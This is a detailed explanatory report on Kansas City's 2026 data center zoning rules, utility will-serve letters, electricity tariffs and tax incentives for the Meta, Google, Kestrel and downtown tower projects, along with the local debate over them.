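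The rule may be hard to apply. A neighbor might hear cooling fans clearly at three in the morning but not at noon, when traffic drowns them out, and two inspectors could disagree about what they heard. A decibel limit avoids this problem because inspectors can measure the sound. However, the usual decibel scale gives little weight to low-pitched sounds, so a data center could pass the test and still keep people awake with its hum. KCUR's phrase "noise limits" could describe either kind of rule, and its report gives no figures.

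Enforcement after a data center opens is up to the city. Zoneomics' copy of the code refers to a procedure for revoking special use permits, which gives the city strong leverage over data centers downtown and in heavy business districts. A data center in a manufacturing district has no special use permit, so if it is too loud, the city would have to pursue it for an ordinary zoning violation.

The Board of Zoning Adjustment could also make noise measurements a condition of a permit. The code already goes further for some businesses, such as day labor agencies. Their permits last two years, and to renew one, the owner must show that the agency has not harmed properties within 500 feet. Neither UMKC nor KCUR mentions a similar check on data centers, so enforcement will probably depend on complaints from neighbors.

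### Distance from homes

The December draft included several types of buffer for Large Format Uses. Each set a distance between homes or public places and the parts of a site most likely to disturb them, such as loading bays, outdoor storage and mechanical equipment. The summer 2025 draft also called for landscaping and screening along public roads.

Other parts of the code set simpler distances. A gas station must be at least 200 feet from a residential district, a towing yard's storage area 500 feet and a building for sorting or transferring solid waste 600 feet. The data center buffers, as UMKC describes them, apply to particular equipment instead of the whole building. A developer could therefore put the building fairly close to homes and the cooling machinery on the far side, where the building would block some of the noise. Equipment buffers may protect neighbors from noise better than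 a fixed distance would, but they do less to limit the visual impact of a large concrete wall.

A minimum distance from the property line has the advantage of applying even if the land next door is empty. Large industrial buildings in Kansas City often go up where developers are also building new housing, such as around the airport. A buffer that depends on existing homes might require nothing on a site if the homes near it haven't been built yet.

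The design standards apply only within 100 feet of a residential or downtown district. That is a short distance for a building that can cover 14 acres, and a data center 150 feet from a row of houses would not have to follow them. The distance is measured to the zoning district, not to individual houses, so a farmhouse in the rural district may not trigger the standards.

UMKC lists green roofs (roofs covered with plants), solar panels and green infrastructure among the acceptable design features. The ordinance's final title, in tldrgov's copy of the January agenda, still includes a definition of green roofs, which suggests that the council kept this part of the draft. These features can improve a building's appearance and reduce rainwater runoff. Rooftop solar panels would supply only a small part of a large data center's electricity.

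### Traffic studies

A traffic impact study can cover truck routes, trips in the busiest hour and total trips per day, as in the code's rules for solid waste transfer stations.

Requiring such a study makes more sense for warehouses than for data centers. Trucks come and go at a distribution warehouse for as long as it operates, while an operating data center has few employees and deliveries. Its traffic is heaviest during construction and when the operator replaces servers. A study limited to normal operations might find almost no traffic, even if neighbors faced years of construction trucks.

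UMKC does not mention a maximum number of trips, so a poor traffic study result would not necessarily stop a project. The study would be most useful when the council has to approve a development plan, because members could then require a new turning lane or a different entrance.

### The ground-floor limit

The limit of half the ground floor is looser than the 2024 standards, which barred data centers from the entire ground floor of any building within 50 feet of a street's right-of-way. KCUR describes the buildings under the new limit only as "close to the street", so the distance may have changed.

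The limit has little effect on how large a data center can be. In a five-story building with floors of equal size, a data center could occupy half the ground floor and all four floors above it, leaving only a tenth of the building for another use. As KCUR describes the rule, that use does not have to be a shop or restaurant, so a lobby might be enough.

Buildings in the downtown loop, the center of the business district, must also meet older rules about their fronts. Windows onto commercial space, or displays of products or art, must make up at least 60% of the street-facing wall between 4 and 10 feet above the sidewalk. New buildings need a working public entrance on the street. KCUR photographed a downtown data center run by Netrality that fills its building's ground floor and has purple film over the windows. These rules would make it harder to repeat that design.

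### What a will-serve letter promises

The January amendment requires will-serve letters from KC Water, the city's water utility, and Evergy, the area's main electric company, according to Smart Cities Dive. That article mentions the letters only for larger data centers, but the city's summary on SpeakEasy KCMO applies the requirement to all data centers. KCUR reports that letters must also come from other public utilities, which could include the gas company.

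The developer needs the letters before the city begins its review. This should keep a project from going through months of hearings before anyone finds out that the local substation cannot support it. Residents can also learn roughly how much power and water the developer expects to need, if the letters include those figures and the city releases them.

A statement of capacity and intent is weaker than a supply contract because it does not set a price or necessarily reserve any capacity. Evergy could in principle write letters for two projects that rely on the same spare capacity, then have enough for only one when it came to sign contracts.

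In Axios' *Kansas City's largest data center project gets $100B green light* (2025), Jason Klindt, Evergy's senior director of external affairs, says large projects often want "more power sooner than we have the ability to provide". Evergy responds with a "stair-step" offer, which increases the supply over time. This lets it keep the reserve that the Southwest Power Pool, the regional grid operator, requires.

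Suppose a campus wants 500 megawatts, and Evergy can supply 100 when it opens and the rest five years later. Evergy could truthfully write that it intends to serve the project. The city would then have to decide whether "adequate" service means enough for the first building or the whole campus. Planners could ask for the supply schedule and tie each phase of construction to it, but the city's summary does not say whether they must.

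The city has more influence over water than over electricity. KC Water is a city department, so the council can decide what KC Water should demand before it writes a letter. Evergy is a private, state-regulated company with a business reason to say yes, because a data center would be one of its largest customers.

### Capacity is not a limit on use

At the December hearing, one resident told KSHB that the city was building infrastructure that "will rob us all of the resources that we need". A will-serve letter addresses part of this concern because it should show that the utility can serve the data center without failing its other customers, but it does not limit how much water or power the data center uses.

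Capacity is the most power a customer can draw at one moment, and consumption is the total used over time. Project Mica, a planned Northland campus, could require up to 500 megawatts, about as much as 400,000 homes, according to Axios' *Port KC approves $10B data hub funding* (2025). Evergy's letter could be identical whether the campus ran at that level all year, using about 4.4 million megawatt-hours, or at half that level, using 2.2 million.

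A data center's power demand can also rise after the city approves it, because operators replace their servers every few years and newer ones often draw more power in the same space. The letter is due with the application, so an operator who needs no new zoning approval would apparently need no new letter. The operator would still have to reach an agreement with Evergy, but no one would have to inform the council or the public.

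The Kansas Department of Commerce's *DC Mythbuster One Pager* (2026) notes that water use depends heavily on the cooling system. Evaporative systems use a lot of water, while air-cooled systems use much less but generally need more electricity. A limit on water alone could therefore push developers toward designs that use more power, so the council would have to consider the two together.

In a comment on the September 2025 draft, posted on the City of Kansas City's document-review site, a resident asked how data centers would cool their machines when the Missouri River runs low, and what checks the city had on their water use. The commenter recalled that low water had once forced the city to build lower intakes. To answer the question about low water, KC Water would have to cover drought as well as normal conditions in its letter, and explain whether a data center would have to cut its use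 before households did.

### Who pays for new power plants and lines

Katie Currid, an organizer with KC Data Center Watchdog, told KCUR that residents should be able to find out why their power bills had gone up. She was concerned that one development might need a new substation, gas power plant or water pumping facility, and that everyone would pay for it.

A will-serve letter confirms that Evergy can serve a project, but it does not establish who will pay for the capacity. Evergy may have enough only because it plans to build more, and state regulators decide how to divide that cost among customers when they set electricity rates. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Data Centers* (2026) lists utility regulation among the main ways states have responded to data centers.

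Missouri's Senate Bill 4, a 2025 law, requires large electric utilities to submit special rate schedules for customers who expect to reach a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more. The schedules must reasonably ensure that these customers' rates reflect the cost of serving them, and that other customers do not pay unjust or unreasonable costs as a result. Evergy's Missouri tariff for very large customers must meet this standard, but the word "reasonably" gives state regulators a lot of discretion.

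How well the tariff protects households depends on its detailed terms. Evergy also serves customers in Kansas, and the terms that Kansas approved in November 2025 show what such a tariff can do. They do not apply in Kansas City, Missouri. According to the Kansas Department of Commerce:

- A very large customer must pay for at least 80% of the demand in its contract, whether it uses the power or not.
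- It must provide collateral worth about two years of minimum bills.
- It must pay for the transmission lines and other upgrades needed to serve its site.

Under the minimum bill, a data center that contracted for 500 megawatts and used only 250 would still pay for 400. Without this rule, Evergy could build for demand that never arrived and then have to recover the money from its other customers. The collateral applies if the data center closes, but two years is short compared with the decades customers usually take to pay off a power plant. If a large data center closed after five years, other customers could still have to cover much of the remaining cost.

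The cost of a new power plant is also harder to assign to one customer than the cost of a new substation, because a plant supplies the whole grid, while a substation beside a campus may serve nobody else. Evergy might have needed a new plant eventually even without the data center. The Kansas Department of Commerce, which promotes investment in the state, says only that the policy is meant to "reduce" direct cost shifting, not that it will end it.

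A smaller data center, such as one in a downtown office building, may need far less than 100 megawatts, so the special schedules that Missouri law requires might not cover it. It would probably pay ordinary business rates. One such facility would have little effect on household bills, but a few dozen together could matter.

### Projects that generate their own power

The ordinance does not require data centers to have their own energy supply, although one commenter on the September draft suggested that it should. The utility rule is an awkward fit for such projects because the applicant must demonstrate adequate utility service even if the data center has its own power plant and might not need Evergy.

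The proof required of a project with its own power plant would depend largely on how much it relied on the grid. If it planned to use Evergy as a backup, Evergy would have to confirm that it could supply the full load when the plant failed, possibly when demand was already high. If the project had no grid connection, a letter from Evergy would mean little, and the planning director might accept engineering plans instead. A plant that burned natural gas would still need a gas supply, so the city could reasonably ask for a letter from the gas company.

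Generating power on site could also create a zoning problem, because a utility-scale power plant needs a special use permit even in a manufacturing district. A developer could argue that the plant is an accessory use, as backup generators normally are, but it is not yet customary for a data center to have a power plant that runs all day. The developer might therefore need a public hearing that a data center connected to the grid could avoid.

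A private power plant would spare Evergy's other customers the cost of a new one, but it could leave neighbors worse off because it would be a constant source of noise and exhaust. In that case, the rules on noise beyond the property line would matter more than the utility letter.

The ordinance also does not require batteries, a more modest form of on-site power that environmental officer Jensen Adams had suggested in January to help the grid.

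### What the council left out

Residents had requested environmental impact assessments, annual reports and limits on energy and water use, but the council adopted none of these. City planners had promised later amendments on these subjects, but SpeakEasy KCMO's project update lists only one later code change, an ordinance about off-street parking.

The most important omission may be the lack of annual reports on electricity and water use. A will-serve letter is a forecast that the utility and the developer make before construction, and without regular reports the public has no simple way to check it. The city could also use the reports to decide whether a limit is necessary and where to set it. Reporting would cost operators little, since their electricity and water use is already metered for billing. Companies may object that the figures reveal how much computing they do, but the city could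 partly address this by publishing combined totals for several sites.

Resolution 250887, which the committee endorsed in October 2025, ordered only a review of whether to require companies to submit reports. According to the UMKC Center for Neighborhoods, the reports would also have covered the "impact on local infrastructure".

An environmental impact assessment would have given residents more information before a vote. It could have covered a project's effect on the city's climate plan and the air pollution from backup generators, which the will-serve letters do not address. But an assessment adds cost and delay, and does not by itself prevent a harmful project. It might have had little effect in a manufacturing district, because the council cannot refuse a use the code permits just because an assessment is unfavorable.

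Adams said in January that local data centers use six times as much energy as the municipal government. The comparison does not show what share of Kansas City's total energy goes to data centers, because the municipal government is only one of many users. Smart Cities Dive, which reported the figure, does not explain how the city calculated it or which data centers it included.

Still, if the comparison is accurate, cutting the municipal government's energy use to zero would save only a sixth of what the data centers use. Their use is also likely to rise, because Meta's campus was only partly in operation when Adams spoke and Project Mica had yet to be built. The effect on emissions depends on where the power comes from. Axios reported an assurance that all approved data center projects will use at least 50% carbon-free energy, but the zoning ordinance does not require this.

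### The study ordered in January

Two weeks after the zoning vote, the council passed Resolution 260075, which requires City Manager Mario Vasquez to study the wider questions about energy, water and incentives, along with data centers' effect on environmental quality.

Vasquez told the council that Kansas City seemed to be "at the cutting edge of regulation" on data centers. He had met city managers from across the country, and many had asked for copies of the ordinance. Its rules had not yet been tested on a large project.

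The study could have provided evidence for limits on energy or water use, which council members told KCUR in January they were interested in adding to the code. But the city does not appear to have published any findings. SpeakEasy KCMO describes the resolution without linking to a report, and local coverage of the data center debate in August does not mention one. The city manager may have reported to council members privately or may still be working on the study.

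### The proposed task force

In August 2026 the Neighborhood Planning and Development Committee was due to consider Ordinance 260638, which would have created another body to study the subject. The Kansas City Data Center Transparency Task Force would have had 13 members and lasted two years. *Activists Oppose Task Force & Demand Kansas City Data Center Ban* (2026), a post on the local politics blog Tony's Kansas City, reproduces much of the ordinance's title.

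The title contains the sponsors' argument. The task force would recommend policies on how the city plans for, regulates and operates data centers. It would look for ways to improve transparency and protect utility customers, and help coordinate changes to the rules. It would also draft guidelines for the community benefits that data centers should provide and consider workforce development. Several of these subjects overlap with Resolution 260075, which suggests that the January study had not settled them.

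The case for a task force is reasonable. Electricity rates and cooling systems are technical subjects, and a council committee that also handles townhouses and parking has limited time for them. A task force that met in public could have questioned Evergy and KC Water directly and examined the will-serve letters from the first few applications to see whether they were useful.

Sunrise Movement KC and KC Data Center Watchdog opposed the task force. Brooke Bowlin, speaking for Sunrise, told KCUR that elected leaders might use it as "an excuse" to delay real protections. In a post on Tony's Kansas City, the activists said the requirements that members be experts in fields such as energy development were too open to interpretation. They also objected that voters would have no control over the mayor's appointees.

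They had some reason to worry about delay. In December the city had already promised later amendments, in January it ordered a study, and a two-year task force could have run until the second half of 2028. The ordinance's title does not bar the council from acting sooner, but members could easily have told residents to wait for the recommendations. The objection to experts is weaker, because someone who understands utility rates is more likely to notice when a tariff shifts costs to households. The city would still have needed to keep people with a financial interest in data centers from dominating the group.

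The committee did not vote on the task force at its meeting on 11 August. *Kansas City Data Center Task Force Delay* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026) quotes a post in which Sunrise reported that the city had taken the ordinance off the agenda and sent it for legal review. Sunrise credited public pressure and predicted that the proposal was unlikely to return. Sunrise wanted the proposal to fail, and a legal review can be routine, but the committee does not appear to have taken it up again.

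The activists then focused on a ban. In mid-November, about 50 people attended a town hall that KC Data Center Watchdog organized at Westport Presbyterian Church, according to a *Kansas City Star* column quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Data Center Ban Coming Soon???* (2026). The activists want the council to ban new data centers citywide and would seek a public vote if it refuses. Higginbotham's *KC leaders who courted data centers now want to slow them down* (2026) reported on 20 November that Mayor Lucas and Port KC were also pulling back on data centers.

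## The Meta campus and other projects approved earlier

In December 2025, a month before the council changed the zoning code, Ledonne counted four hyperscale data center projects in the Northland, of which only Meta's was open. The new rules do not affect most of this construction, and they do not change the tax incentives for it, which can total billions of dollars.

### Meta's campus at Golden Plains

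Meta built its campus in Golden Plains Technology Park, on former farmland beside US Highway 169. The business magazine Ingram's reports in *KC Council sets stage for $8.2 billion in Golden Plains Tech Park* that the city rezoned 882.5 acres there in 2020 for 16 data center buildings with 5.5 million square feet of floor space. In April 2021 the council voted unanimously for the park's development plan and for industrial revenue bonds, which lower the developers' taxes. KCUR's *A Massive Northland Data Center Could Help Kansas City* gives the area as 767 acres and reports that the developers, Diode Ventures and Velvet Tech Services, expected the project to take about 11 years to build and to create about 360 full-time jobs with average wages of $85,000.

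Meta chose the site in 2022 and planned to spend more than $800 million on a campus of nearly a million square feet that would open in 2024, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Parson Announces Meta Selects Kansas City*. The first phase opened a year late, on 20 August 2025. By then the campus had grown to 1.4 million square feet, with three data center buildings and a warehouse, according to KCUR's *Meta's Kansas City data center just came online* (2025).

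The extra space is probably the third data center building. *Kansas City Meta Data Center 3 (KCM3)* (2025), a University of Illinois report on a student site visit in March 2025, gives the building's planned size as about 500,000 square feet and the cost of the first two, which are connected, as roughly $1.2 billion. In January 2026 KCUR still described additional buildings as under development.

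Meta (2025) says it is investing over $1 billion in the campus and expects it to support more than 100 jobs when fully operational, compared with an average of 1,500 skilled trade workers on site at the peak of construction. That $1 billion may not cover everything Meta plans, since council member Kevin O'Neill called the campus a "$4 billion project" in 2023, according to KCUR's *Kansas City tells Meta developer to hire more minority firms*. Servers could account for much of the difference, since they can cost more than the buildings that house them.

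### Meta's power and water use

The campus used 22,963 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). That is an average of about 2.6 megawatts. The campus had not opened yet, so the figure is a poor guide to its eventual use. Meta's campus in DeKalb, Illinois, used 16,934 megawatt-hours in 2022 and 372,339 in 2024. Meta's much older campus in Altoona, Iowa, used almost 1.6 million megawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 180 megawatts.

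Meta says it matches the Kansas City campus's electricity use with 100% clean and renewable energy, meaning it buys enough renewable power to cover the total. For 2024, Meta reported 12,993 metric tons of emissions from the campus's electricity based on the local grid that served it, and zero after counting those purchases.

Ledonne reports in *Kansas City data centers could use millions of gallons of water* that Meta's water contract allows up to 9.5 million gallons a day, about 4% of what the city can treat. Actual use in 2024 averaged about 30,000 gallons a day. All of Meta's data centers worldwide, including leased ones, together averaged about 3 million gallons a day that year. The contract limit is probably meant to leave room for hot days and future buildings.

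### Google's two campuses

Google began its first Kansas City campus in March 2024, east of Interstate 435 near the Worlds of Fun amusement park. The research group Epoch AI follows the construction through satellite images. Its *Google Kansas City East* (2026) reports that the first of four buildings was almost complete in April 2026 and that Google had cleared the ground for the fourth. Epoch AI projected that the first building would begin operating around August, with 105 megawatts of power for its computers. It estimated the capital cost at $4 billion, although Google had announced a $1 billion project.

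The second campus is Project Mica, on about 500 acres near the interchange of Interstate 435 and US 169. Google confirmed in February 2026 that it was behind the project, and construction had already begun, according to Keegan's *Google announces construction underway for second data center campus in Kansas City*. The trade site Baxtel reports five data centers totaling 1.56 million square feet. Google would not give a completion date, but said its data centers usually take 18 to 24 months to build.

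Google's campus may need more than the 500 megawatts first reported, since project documents mention nearly 700, according to Axios' *Google confirms $10B Project Mica in KC* (2026). Google will be the first customer on Evergy's new tariff for very large users, which applies to those with a monthly peak demand of at least 75 megawatts. In February there was still no figure for permanent jobs.

### Project Kestrel

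Port KC announced Project Kestrel, a $100 billion campus, in August 2025. The developer, Shenandoah Computing, plans six buildings over 20 years on land just north of the airport, according to Axios. Port KC's chief executive, Jon Stephens, attributed the cost to roads, water and fiber as well as the technology inside the buildings.

Ingram's (2025) reported that the first phase would begin in 2026 and that the whole campus would have up to 1.8 million square feet. The industry directory Data Center Map describes Shenandoah as a Google affiliate that bought 430 acres for the project in March 2026. The directory still listed the campus as "announced" at that point, so construction had probably not begun.

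### Whether these projects can finish under the old rules

Companies can almost certainly follow the old rules to finish buildings that were under construction in January 2026. The old rules are less certain to cover buildings that had not been started by then, even those in an approved plan.

Neither KCUR nor the city's project page on SpeakEasy KCMO mentions a special rule for existing projects. The utility letters are due with the application, so a developer whose application the city approved years ago has nothing new to file.

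Under U.S. zoning law, the owner of a lawful building can usually keep using it after the rules change, and a developer with a valid permit who has done substantial work can usually finish. Projects that are still only planned have less protection, and how much depends on state law and the terms of the approval. Google continued construction at both of its sites after the council vote.

An older project would most likely come under the new rules through a new application. A developer who wanted to build outside the approved site would probably need to file one, and might also need a rezoning. Changes within the site can also require a council vote. In July 2026, for example, a council committee had on its agenda an amendment to an approved plan for shops on just 1.27 acres, according to UMKC. An amendment that added a data center building or substantially enlarged one would probably have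 to meet the new standards, at least for the part that changed. Moving a driveway probably would not make the standards apply to the rest of the campus.

Old approvals can also lapse. In July, the Board of Zoning Adjustment considered a tow lot that had operated since 2009 under a variance, an exception to a zoning standard. City staff found no proof that the owner had ever planted the required landscaping, so they treated the variance as lapsed, and the business needed a new one to continue. A data center plan is a different kind of approval, but a developer who ignored its conditions could face a similar problem.

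Meta's third building was under construction ten months before the vote, so the new rules should not affect it. It is less clear whether they apply to the rest of Golden Plains. The 2020 rezoning covered 16 buildings, and Meta's campus accounts for three of them and about a quarter of the planned floor space. If Meta or another company builds one of the other 13 as planned, it can argue that the 2020 approval covers the building. The city could reply that a building needing a new permit must meet the current standards.

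The city rezoned the land specifically for data centers, so that dispute would probably be about noise, buffers and utility letters, not about whether a data center can go there. But the earlier approval would not cover an expansion beyond 5.5 million square feet.

The first buildings of Google's Project Mica are in the same position as Meta's third building. Google's Project Kestrel has a weaker claim to be covered by the old rules if its developer had no zoning approval or permit by January, because a Port KC vote on bonds is not a zoning approval. Even so, the new rules may add few requirements for Kestrel, because its buildings would average 300,000 square feet and KCUR says the Large Format Use standards start at 500,000.

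### How Chapter 100 bonds reduce taxes

Chapter 100 of Missouri's statutes lets a city issue bonds for a private industrial project and take legal ownership of it. The city leases the property back to the developer, whose rent repays the bonds. The developer often buys the bonds itself, so its rent comes back to it as bond payments. The developer benefits because city-owned property is exempt from property tax. It usually agrees to make smaller payments in lieu of taxes, known as PILOTs.

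Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a data center. Property tax on the land is already $10,000 a year, and the new building would normally add $2 million a year. The city issues $100 million in bonds and takes title. Under the formula the council approved for Golden Plains, the developer pays the full tax on the land and a quarter of the tax on the new building, or $510,000 a year. The developer saves $1.5 million a year, or $37.5 million over 25 years if the tax stays the same.

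In this example, the investment and the bonds are both $100 million, while the tax forgone is $37.5 million. If the developer built only half the project, the city would still have authorized $100 million in bonds, but the investment and the tax forgone would both fall by about half.

The city's usual policy is less generous. It limits the reduction to 50% for 10 years, which would save the same developer $10 million. Golden Plains received an exception, according to Ingram's, in *Proposed Northland data center passes first wave of approval, incentive request*, which also itemized the city's estimates for the park:

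| Golden Plains, if fully built | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Maximum bonds | $103.8 billion |
| Property tax forgone on land and buildings | $2.8 billion |
| Property tax forgone on equipment | $5.2 billion |
| Sales tax forgone on construction materials | $232.1 million |
| PILOTs during the 25-year reductions | $841.6 million |
| Taxes on land and buildings after the reductions end | $954.5 million |
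| Taxes on equipment after its exemptions end | $1.5 billion |

The three forgone amounts add up to the reported $8.2 billion. The plan lasts 37 years because each phase gets its own 25-year reduction and the phases start at different times. Nearly two-thirds of the total is tax on equipment, which is exempt for five years after purchase. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many servers the companies buy and how often they replace them. If they never build most of the 16 buildings, the cost to the public will be far below $8.2 billion, and the payments will also be far smaller than projected.

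Some accounts of the package are misleading. KCUR's 2023 article says the plan lets Meta pay no property taxes on the development for 25 years. This omits the payments in lieu of taxes (PILOTs). KCUR's 2021 report put the expected PILOTs at $1.8 billion, but that figure appears to include the ordinary taxes due on land and buildings after the reductions end. Including equipment taxes, local governments would receive about $3.3 billion over the life of the plan.

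### The "hundred billion dollars" in tax breaks

By January, Port KC had approved up to $10 billion in bonds for Project Mica and up to $100 billion for Project Kestrel. Both amounts are limits on private financing. The developer must repay Kestrel's bonds within 35 years, and Stephens told Axios that the project involved no public dollars. KCUR reported that month that Port KC had given data center projects more than $100 billion in tax breaks. This is almost certainly a mistake, as KCUR seems to have added the two bond limits together.

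The tax cost is much lower but still large. The estimated tax forgone at Golden Plains was about 8% of the maximum bonds, and the same percentage of $110 billion would be almost $9 billion. This is only a rough guide because the terms differ. Mica has a 75% property tax exemption for 25 years, while Data Center Map reports a 35-year exemption for Kestrel that also covers equipment.

Kestrel's incentives may not have been final. KSHB 41's *Tech firm eyes development for 6 data centers* describes the August 2025 proposal as one to "induce" the bonds, a preliminary step. In another Port KC case, a redevelopment of the Country Club Plaza, the agency could not issue any incentives until after a second vote, according to KCUR (2025).

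### Why zoning does not govern incentives

Tax incentives are decided separately from zoning approval, under different laws and often by different bodies. Golden Plains needed a rezoning in 2020 and a separate council vote on its bonds in 2021. Port KC's board decides on incentives under Chapter 68, the state law on port authorities, and the state approves sales tax exemptions. A data center can therefore meet every zoning standard and receive no incentives, or receive incentives before it has permission to build.

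The council has some influence over the incentives it grants directly. In 2023 it voted 11–1 to change its contract with Meta after a report alleged that city officials had let the company avoid the rules on hiring minority- and woman-owned firms. Of the contracted businesses, 5.5% were minority-owned. The new terms required 14.7% minority-owned and 14.4% woman-owned businesses, as well as monthly reports to the city.

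It has less control over Port KC, although the agency's board includes one council member, O'Neill, who sponsored the change to Meta's contract. KCUR's *This Obscure Kansas City Agency Does Not Need Your Approval* shows that critics wanted elected leaders to have more oversight of the agency well before the data center boom.

### Port KC's case and its critics

Port KC says Project Kestrel will bring in more than $110 million in new tax revenue over the term of the bonds, from land that yields $1,400 a year, according to the Platte County Landmark (2025). The developer would also pay $2.62 million to a new workforce development center during the first five years. Stephens told Axios he wanted Kansas City to stay competitive in attracting technology companies.

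The comparison with $1,400 is fair if the land would otherwise stay empty, but the site is in an industrial park, where another business might have paid more. Port KC's deal also looks weak compared with Golden Plains, which has about three times Kestrel's planned floor space but nearly eight times the expected payments. The two estimates may not count the same things, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

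Stephens said that each Kestrel building could employ more than 200 people, including contracted security and trade workers. Data Center Map gives a much lower figure of 50 full-time jobs for each construction phase. Port KC commissioner Morgan Said, who cast the only vote against the project, argued that incentives "should target job creation and housing construction". The Golden Plains figures support Said's point about jobs. If the developers' forecasts are right, the city and other local governments will forgo about $23 million in taxes for each permanent job. Data centers also bring construction jobs and later tax revenue, but they are an inefficient way to create long-term employment.

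Port KC has a better argument on infrastructure, since a large project can pay for roads and fiber that other businesses will use. A KC Water manager also told Ledonne that developers bear the extra cost of getting water to their sites. However, the public sometimes pays part of the cost of infrastructure. Google's contract for its first campus requires the company to pay for initial infrastructure but makes the city responsible for the public water system work needed to serve the campus.

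Critics also object to the secrecy of the deals. Port KC authorized Project Mica's bonds in July 2025, but Google did not confirm its involvement until February 2026, after construction had begun. The expected water use of Google's first campus is confidential, although Epoch AI's images show evaporative cooling towers, which use a lot of water. Katie Currid of KC Data Center Watchdog asked why the city was "giving all this tax money away" without telling residents what was happening.

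The Port KC board accepts public testimony in person or in writing, but residents cannot properly judge a deal without knowing which company it is for or how much water the project will use.

### Incentive changes since January 2026

The council ordered a study of incentives in January, and a proposed task force would also have examined ways for the city to raise revenue. Neither is known to have led to a change in the rules for data center incentives.

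In March, Port KC considered requiring developers to pay prevailing wages, which the state sets for each trade, on data centers costing $3 million or more. The requirement would have applied to projects that Port KC finances through bonds and leases back to their developers. The board could have waived it for individual projects, according to Port KC's *Board of Commissioners Meeting Minutes* (2026) and the attached proposal. In February, the board had put the subject off until the city updated its own policies. The city council passed changes to its prevailing wage and affordable housing policies on 7 May, according to tldrgov (2026). Port KC's proposal would have helped construction workers but would not have reduced the tax exemptions.

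On 11 May a Port KC committee delayed a decision on another data center developer's request for incentives (Bleha, 2026, *Port KC considering plan for AI factory and research facility*). Port KC's pullback from data centers, reported in November, could affect future requests but does not by itself cancel existing agreements.

Missouri also exempts approved data centers from state and local sales taxes on construction materials, equipment and utilities for a set number of years. *Data centers exempted from sales and use taxes* (Renaud, 2026) reports that the state had approved 13 projects by March 2026. The program had already exempted about $786 million, and approved projects were eligible for another $1.6 billion through 2039, according to *Proposal Related to Chapter 144, RSMo* (Missouri State Auditor's Office, 2026), which collects official responses to a proposed ballot measure to repeal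 the exemption.

State budget officials assumed that the repeal would take effect in January 2027 if voters approved it in November 2026, but it is unclear whether the measure reached the ballot. The repeal would not affect companies that already had approval. Clay County, which contains part of the Northland, estimated that the repeal would bring it about $500,000 a year. That estimate may be far too low for a period of heavy construction, because the county counted only utilities and building costs. At the same tax rate, $1 billion of servers would yield another $8.75 million.

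## The downtown data center tower the council rejected

On 12 November 2026, the city council unanimously rejected a 20-story data center at 10th and Central streets in downtown Kansas City, according to *Kansas City denies downtown data center* (Keegan, 2026). The developer, a Miami real estate fund named Revitalization Unlimited, had proposed to demolish the Western Newspaper Union building to make room for the tower. The city could probably have refused the project under its old zoning code, but the January rules gave it a stronger basis for doing so.

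### The design

The fund filed its plans in June. They showed a tower 384 feet tall with 140,880 square feet of floor space, according to Crow (2026) in *Developer Wants to Build 20-Story Data Center Tower*. The site, at 934 Central Street, covers only 0.23 acres. The architecture firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill (SOM) therefore designed the tower with the servers, cooling equipment and power supply stacked vertically, as Dezeen's *SOM designs "vertical data center" for Downtown Kansas City* describes. A coffee shop of 4,000 to 5,000 square feet would have faced the street.

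Data Center Map's *304 West 10th Street*, named for the site's other address, lists 18 data center floors and 30 megawatts of capacity, less than a third of what Epoch AI expects from the first building on Google's eastern campus. SOM's Geoff Bird told residents that some data centers must be close to their users because distance delays data transfer.

The tower would have put a gas-fueled power plant on its neighbors' block, running day and night to supply the data center's electricity. The plant would have used fuel cells, which produce power through a chemical reaction instead of burning the gas but still emit carbon dioxide. Diesel generators, tested monthly, would have provided backup, according to KCUR's *Kansas City could get a 20-story data center* (2026). The gas company Spire confirmed that it would provide infrastructure for the project. Bird said the tower would not affect residents'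 electricity costs, which is plausible because Evergy would not have had to supply its power.

Steve Austin, the fund's chief executive, estimated that the tower could bring in $20 million to $25 million a year in property taxes on the building and its equipment. If those annual taxes were about 2% of the property's value, the tower and its contents would have to be worth at least $1 billion. A 30-megawatt building would probably reach that value only if tenants filled it with expensive servers, and the revenue would fall as the servers aged. Austin said the estimate was not a guarantee: "We have no idea if this project's even financeable." Unlike the developers of the Northland campuses, the fund did not plan to ask for a local tax abatement.

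### How much water the tower would use

Bird said the tower would use 70% as much water each year as a typical 18-hole golf course in Kansas City. KCUR converted this to nearly 140 million gallons, which implies that a typical course uses about 200 million gallons a year.

Two hundred million gallons a year is far too high for a golf course in Kansas City. An 18-hole course has around 100 acres of maintained turf, and that much water would cover it to a depth of about six feet. The city gets a little over three feet of rain a year. If a course needs about one foot of irrigation on top of the rain, it uses roughly 33 million gallons a year. The tower would then use about 23 million gallons a year, or a little over 60,000 a day.

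The tower's heat output provides a second check on KCUR's figure. If the servers ran at 30 megawatts all year and the building removed all their heat by evaporating water, it would need about 100 million gallons for evaporation alone. Cooling towers also discard some water to prevent a buildup of minerals. The figure is therefore physically possible, but only for a building that relied almost entirely on evaporation and always ran near full power.

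Bird described a closed-loop system, which recirculates the same fluid past the servers. Such a system still has to release its heat somewhere, and SOM's diagram shows evaporative cooling equipment at the top of the tower, according to Dezeen. The tower would probably have used closer to 23 million gallons of water than 140 million. KC Water would have needed an engineering estimate, rather than a comparison with a golf course, to judge whether it could serve the building.

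### The easement on the old building

The Western Newspaper Union sold partly printed newspapers to small-town publishers, and its Kansas City headquarters dates from 1900. The building has been on the National Register of Historic Places since 2007. When Revitalization Unlimited bought it in December 2025, it had tenants and had recently been renovated. Austin said in January that the building was profitable as it stood, according to Axios' *Data center tower may not replace historic downtown building* (2026).

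On 31 December, the fund gave the Barn Group Land Trust, a nonprofit in Georgia, a preservation easement on the building, which permanently restricts what any owner can do with the property. Sorrell (2026), in *Kansas City Killed the Data Center*, quotes the deed, which forbids demolition except through a narrow process after accidental damage. Only a court can end the restriction. KCUR reported that the easement protects the building until the project's plans are final, but the deed, which is better evidence, protects it "in perpetuity".

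The fund nevertheless began work on a tower within weeks. Its architects asked to meet city planning staff in January, and Austin presented the proposal to the Downtown Neighborhood Association in March.

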